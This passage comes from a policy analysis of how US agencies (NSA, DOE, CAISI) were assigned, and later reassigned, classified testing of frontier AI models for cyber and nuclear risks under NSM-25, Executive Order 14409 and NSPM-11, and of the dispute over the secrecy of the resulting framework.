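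But the task force is indirect evidence about the February 2025 deadline. If the NSA was still working out in 2026 how to run commercial models on its most secret networks, it may not have had a routine way to test them there a year earlier. This evidence is suggestive at best, because connecting a model to a working intelligence network is riskier than testing it on an isolated classified computer, and NNSA had already tested Claude in a Top Secret environment in 2024.

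In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He said many conversations were under way with companies that develop frontier models. He did not name the companies or say which models the NSA was using or whether anyone had given it an unreleased one.

Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things, such as using a model through a company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or obtaining it for security testing. Kosiba's remarks are good evidence that the NSA wanted access to all models. They also suggest that the agency didn't yet have that access, though it could have tested some models.

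### What the June 2026 order implies about the 2025 deadline

On June 2, 2026, more than 15 months after the NSA's deadline, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. NSM-25 remained in force for three more days. One possible explanation for the new order is that the NSA had never built the earlier capability.

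The wording gives this some support. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process. Elsewhere, the order uses "establish or expand" for cybersecurity programs and "expand" for a federal hiring scheme. Both terms allow for building on existing work, but the order uses neither for the benchmarking process. It also doesn't mention the AI Security Center or the task that NSM-25 had given the center.

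Other evidence from the same months is consistent with the NSA not yet having a large testing programme. According to Defense One, Kosiba spoke after officials had spent months discussing the NSA's proper role in American AI competitiveness. Horizon noted in June that some evaluation work might be moving from CAISI to agencies such as the NSA. That speculation would be odd if everyone involved knew the NSA already had a large programme, although a secret one might not be widely known.

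But the White House also had reasons to order a new process even if the old capability worked. NSM-25 required the NSA to measure how much a model could help an attacker, but set no pass mark. The 2026 order required a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Tests alone can't set that threshold, because the agencies also have to agree which results matter and how high a score is too high. IAPS, a think tank working on AI policy, noted that the order left open which factors would decide this.

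Tests designed for the models of early 2025 might also be too easy to show differences between models like Mythos, so even an agency that had met its deadline could have needed new tests. And the president was about to rescind his predecessor's memorandum, so he had little reason to credit work done under it.

Unlike the wording, the new deadline suggests that the NSA may already have had tests to start from. Trump gave the agencies 60 days, half the time Biden had allowed the NSA, even though the task now included setting a threshold and involved several departments. This is weak evidence, though, because presidents often set deadlines that agencies can't meet.

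The White House's desire for a threshold is enough to explain the new order, so the order alone is weak evidence of whether the NSA had complied with the old one. The drafters' wording slightly suggests that the capability was missing or incomplete. The NSA probably had people who could test a model's hacking ability, and may have lent them to CAISI, but there is no public sign that by February 2025 it had a classified system it could apply quickly to each new model.

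The lack of public evidence is less significant for the NSA than it would be for DOE. DOE's budget requests describe its nuclear testing in some detail, whereas Congress sets out intelligence agencies' spending in a classified schedule. The NSA also had less reason to publicise a success, since describing its tests could reveal which hacking techniques it considers important. NSM-25 required the NSA to give an account of its work by July 21, 2025. That account would probably settle the matter, but the memorandum did not require anyone to publish it.

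## What replaced the assignments in 2025 and 2026

Biden issued NSM-25 because his Executive Order 14110 called for such a memorandum. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, but the memorandum was a separate directive and stayed in force for more than 16 months afterward.

Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes this as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI. The testing orders in NSM-25 don't fit that description well, because they bound agencies, while companies could refuse. Trump did not rescind the memorandum until June 5, 2026, over 19 months after Biden signed it.

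Agencies may not have been following the memorandum in that period, even if it was still legally in force. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, pointed out that Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it before issuing any formal document. Such an instruction might leave no public trace.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. According to Horizon, the center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its mandate to lead evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security, but its future was uncertain at the time. Michael Kratsios, the new president's science adviser, suggested that DOE, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could take on the evaluation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

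The White House published its AI Action Plan the next month. Klare emphasises the plan's hands-off approach to companies, which the plan justified by a race with China. But the plan also recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with developers and other expert agencies. The plan therefore still supported government testing, but it gave neither DOE nor the NSA a new deadline.

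Klare attributes the administration's later change of course partly to its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and partly to Mythos, which made AI-assisted hacking a more urgent concern. When CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp break with the earlier approach. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks later.

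### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump assigned cyber testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Treasury was new to AI policy. Horizon traces its role to Mythos, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year. The NSA probably has most of the three agencies' relevant expertise.

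The text that the White House published sets out a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that definition. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
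3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they designed the process. But the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce before designating a model.

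The 30 days in the order limit how early the government can get a model, unlike DOE's 30-day limit in NSM-25. If a company planned to give a model to its trusted partners on October 1, the government could have it as early as September 1, but the company could also wait until a week before the partners' date to offer it. The agencies have no deadline for finishing a test. They can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order requires no report to the President.

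Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Developers can decline to participate, and the order gives the NSA's director no power to block the release of a covered model.

Some observers doubt that the process will stay voluntary in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls it a de facto licensing system. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* explains that the government could use procurement, research funding and export controls to pressure a company that declined. The Commerce Department had already used export controls in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. The concern is reasonable, but it is about what the government could do, not a penalty that any company has suffered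 for declining a test.

### What NSPM-11 requires of the NSA and DOE

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Its main purpose is to get AI into use faster at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, so most of its testing provisions concern whether the government can rely on the AI it uses. The testing under section 3.3 of NSM-25 concerned what somebody else could do with a model.

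The Pentagon, DOE, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, had until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. One threat they had to address was malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The partnerships "may include" joint red-teaming, which would let NNSA keep testing companies' models for nuclear knowledge, but the agencies could comply without doing any.

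The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence also had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI for national security. DOE had to develop ways of applying AI to national security missions through its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science. White House officials were to consult DOE and the NSA on a plan, due on September 3, for secure computing facilities. The plan should include an AI "test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

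The contract rules in NSPM-11 could also affect testing. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, such as the demand that no vendor be able to disable a system the military depends on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for "test and evaluation arrangements", among other grounds. With such an exception, an agency that had to drop a company as a supplier could keep testing that company's models.

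*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents differing views of how much had changed. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks that Biden routed frontier testing through NIST and that Trump has brought it in-house. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. Nguyen is right about the direction, but Biden had already assigned the classified cyber tests to the NSA and all nuclear tests to DOE. The bigger change is in which duties the White House restated.

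| Duty | NSM-25 (2024) | Published texts of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber testing | NSA, in coordination with AISI | NSA, Treasury and CISA, after consulting Commerce |
| Deciding when a model is too capable | No threshold | NSA director, using a classified threshold |
| Unclassified testing and contact with developers | AISI | No agency named |
| Nuclear and radiological testing | DOE, with an initial evaluation within 30 days of delivery | No agency named |
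| Classified chemical and biological testing | Roadmap and pilot project | No agency named |
| Passing on results | To AISI within 30 days | To developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Yearly findings for the President | DOE and AISI | No equivalent |
| Standard methods for testing the government's own AI | Agencies test systems they may buy | NSA and Director of National Intelligence, by October 3, 2026 |

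### Whether DOE's nuclear testing could continue

The published texts of the executive order and NSPM-11 do not repeat DOE's duty to test models for nuclear and radiological risk, its 30-day limit or its yearly assessment. The executive order concerns cyber capabilities and does not name DOE, although the lead agencies can bring in other agencies where appropriate. NSPM-11 gives DOE several other jobs.

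That does not prove that NNSA stopped testing. Withdrawing an order to do something does not forbid it, and Trump specified that NSPM-11 does not impair agencies' legal authority. DOE's responsibility for nuclear weapons and the information about them comes from statute. NNSA red-teamed Claude before NSM-25, so it evidently did not need the memorandum's permission.

The White House also promised a classified annex to NSPM-11 by September 3, 2026, "to address sensitive national security issues". Testing AI models for nuclear risks would be an obvious topic, but the annex could equally be about foreign threats, the main subject of NSM-25's annex.

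There is no good public evidence that the work continued either. DOE's fiscal 2027 budget request included plans for nuclear assessments, but it dates from April 2026, two months before the rescission, when NSM-25 still required the tests. DOE may have kept those plans after the rescission.

The loss of the written duty matters even if the testing continued, because an agency short of money tends to protect the tasks it must do. NNSA could now let the work lapse without disobeying any published order, and no published order requires anyone to tell the President each year what information about nuclear weapons the latest models can provide.

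### Progress since June 2026

The agencies had until August 1 to carry out the testing part of Executive Order 14409. On August 3 a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The statement applied to the terms on which companies hand over models, but not to the classified benchmark or the threshold, which are both needed to determine whether a model is covered.

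Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. Campus Technology cites a Politico report that the companies wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference during development, and that the White House agreed. On August 4 officials went through the finished framework with a wider group that included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that the White House had no plan to publish the framework.

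In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against several agencies over the undisclosed framework. The plaintiff, the advocacy group Protect Democracy, obtained 132 pages of records within about two weeks, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner listed some open questions, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

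The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which NSM-25 had expressly required DOE to be able to test. The NSA may still be able to test them outside the framework, because the order to build a benchmark applies to "AI models" in general. But it would be testing them after release, when a bad result is least useful because the developer can no longer recall the model.

Outsiders will find it harder to check whether agencies meet the deadlines in NSPM-11. The White House wanted to review the NSA's standard test methods before publication, and asked for publication only "where appropriate". It did not require publication of the annex, the computing plan or the company partnerships, so the agencies could have met both the September 3 and October 3 deadlines without publishing anything.

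### CAISI loses its public voice

On June 9, 2026, four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

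Some of the objections came from the President's own party. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on June 26. He supported the effort to secure government systems and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. CAISI had published security flaws it found in DeepSeek's models, which Budd argued helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The example is strong because anyone can download these models, so a warning about them only helps the public if it is published.

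The day before Budd's letter, the House Science Committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

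By October the administration had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters also noted that the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. Commerce staff may therefore do more of the testing than the order's word "consultation" suggests, though under White House direction.

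The US center for AI safety still publishes on how to test models, but the public has lost its reports on how particular models performed. In October, Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the center, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. On November 24 the center itself asked for comments on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra help that a model gives its user.) ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, is therefore slightly too broad in stating that the center has stopped publishing its research.

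### The arguments over the new arrangement

The administration's case for replacing NSM-25 is mostly about AI adoption. A White House fact sheet calls the memorandum "an outdated document" that burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Trump added in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals pressed ahead. None of these complaints is about testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The White House may have found it easier to replace the whole memorandum than to keep parts of it.

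Some critics are concerned with issues other than testing. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, objects that Trump dropped NSM-25's accompanying framework, which prohibited some government uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others.

The administration has offered less of an argument for secrecy. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Campus Technology makes a better case, arguing that detailed tests of offensive skill could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. That justifies hiding the test questions, and perhaps the threshold. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from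 knowing how a company applies for a test or which agency handles its model.

Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, made a similar distinction in a letter of August 3, which requested a public framework and an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked who would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the rules published.

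People also disagree about who should do the testing. OpenAI and others have argued for a civilian agency instead of an intelligence service. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials close to the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

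NSM-25 publicly listed each agency's tasks and deadlines, though it did not require DOE or the NSA to publish their results either. For cyber testing, much of the detail about tasks and deadlines is now in a framework that only the participating companies and the government have seen.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation concedes that another layer of review would take time and money. But the centers it names already have secure facilities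 and Pentagon contracts, so they could check the NSA's tests without making them public.
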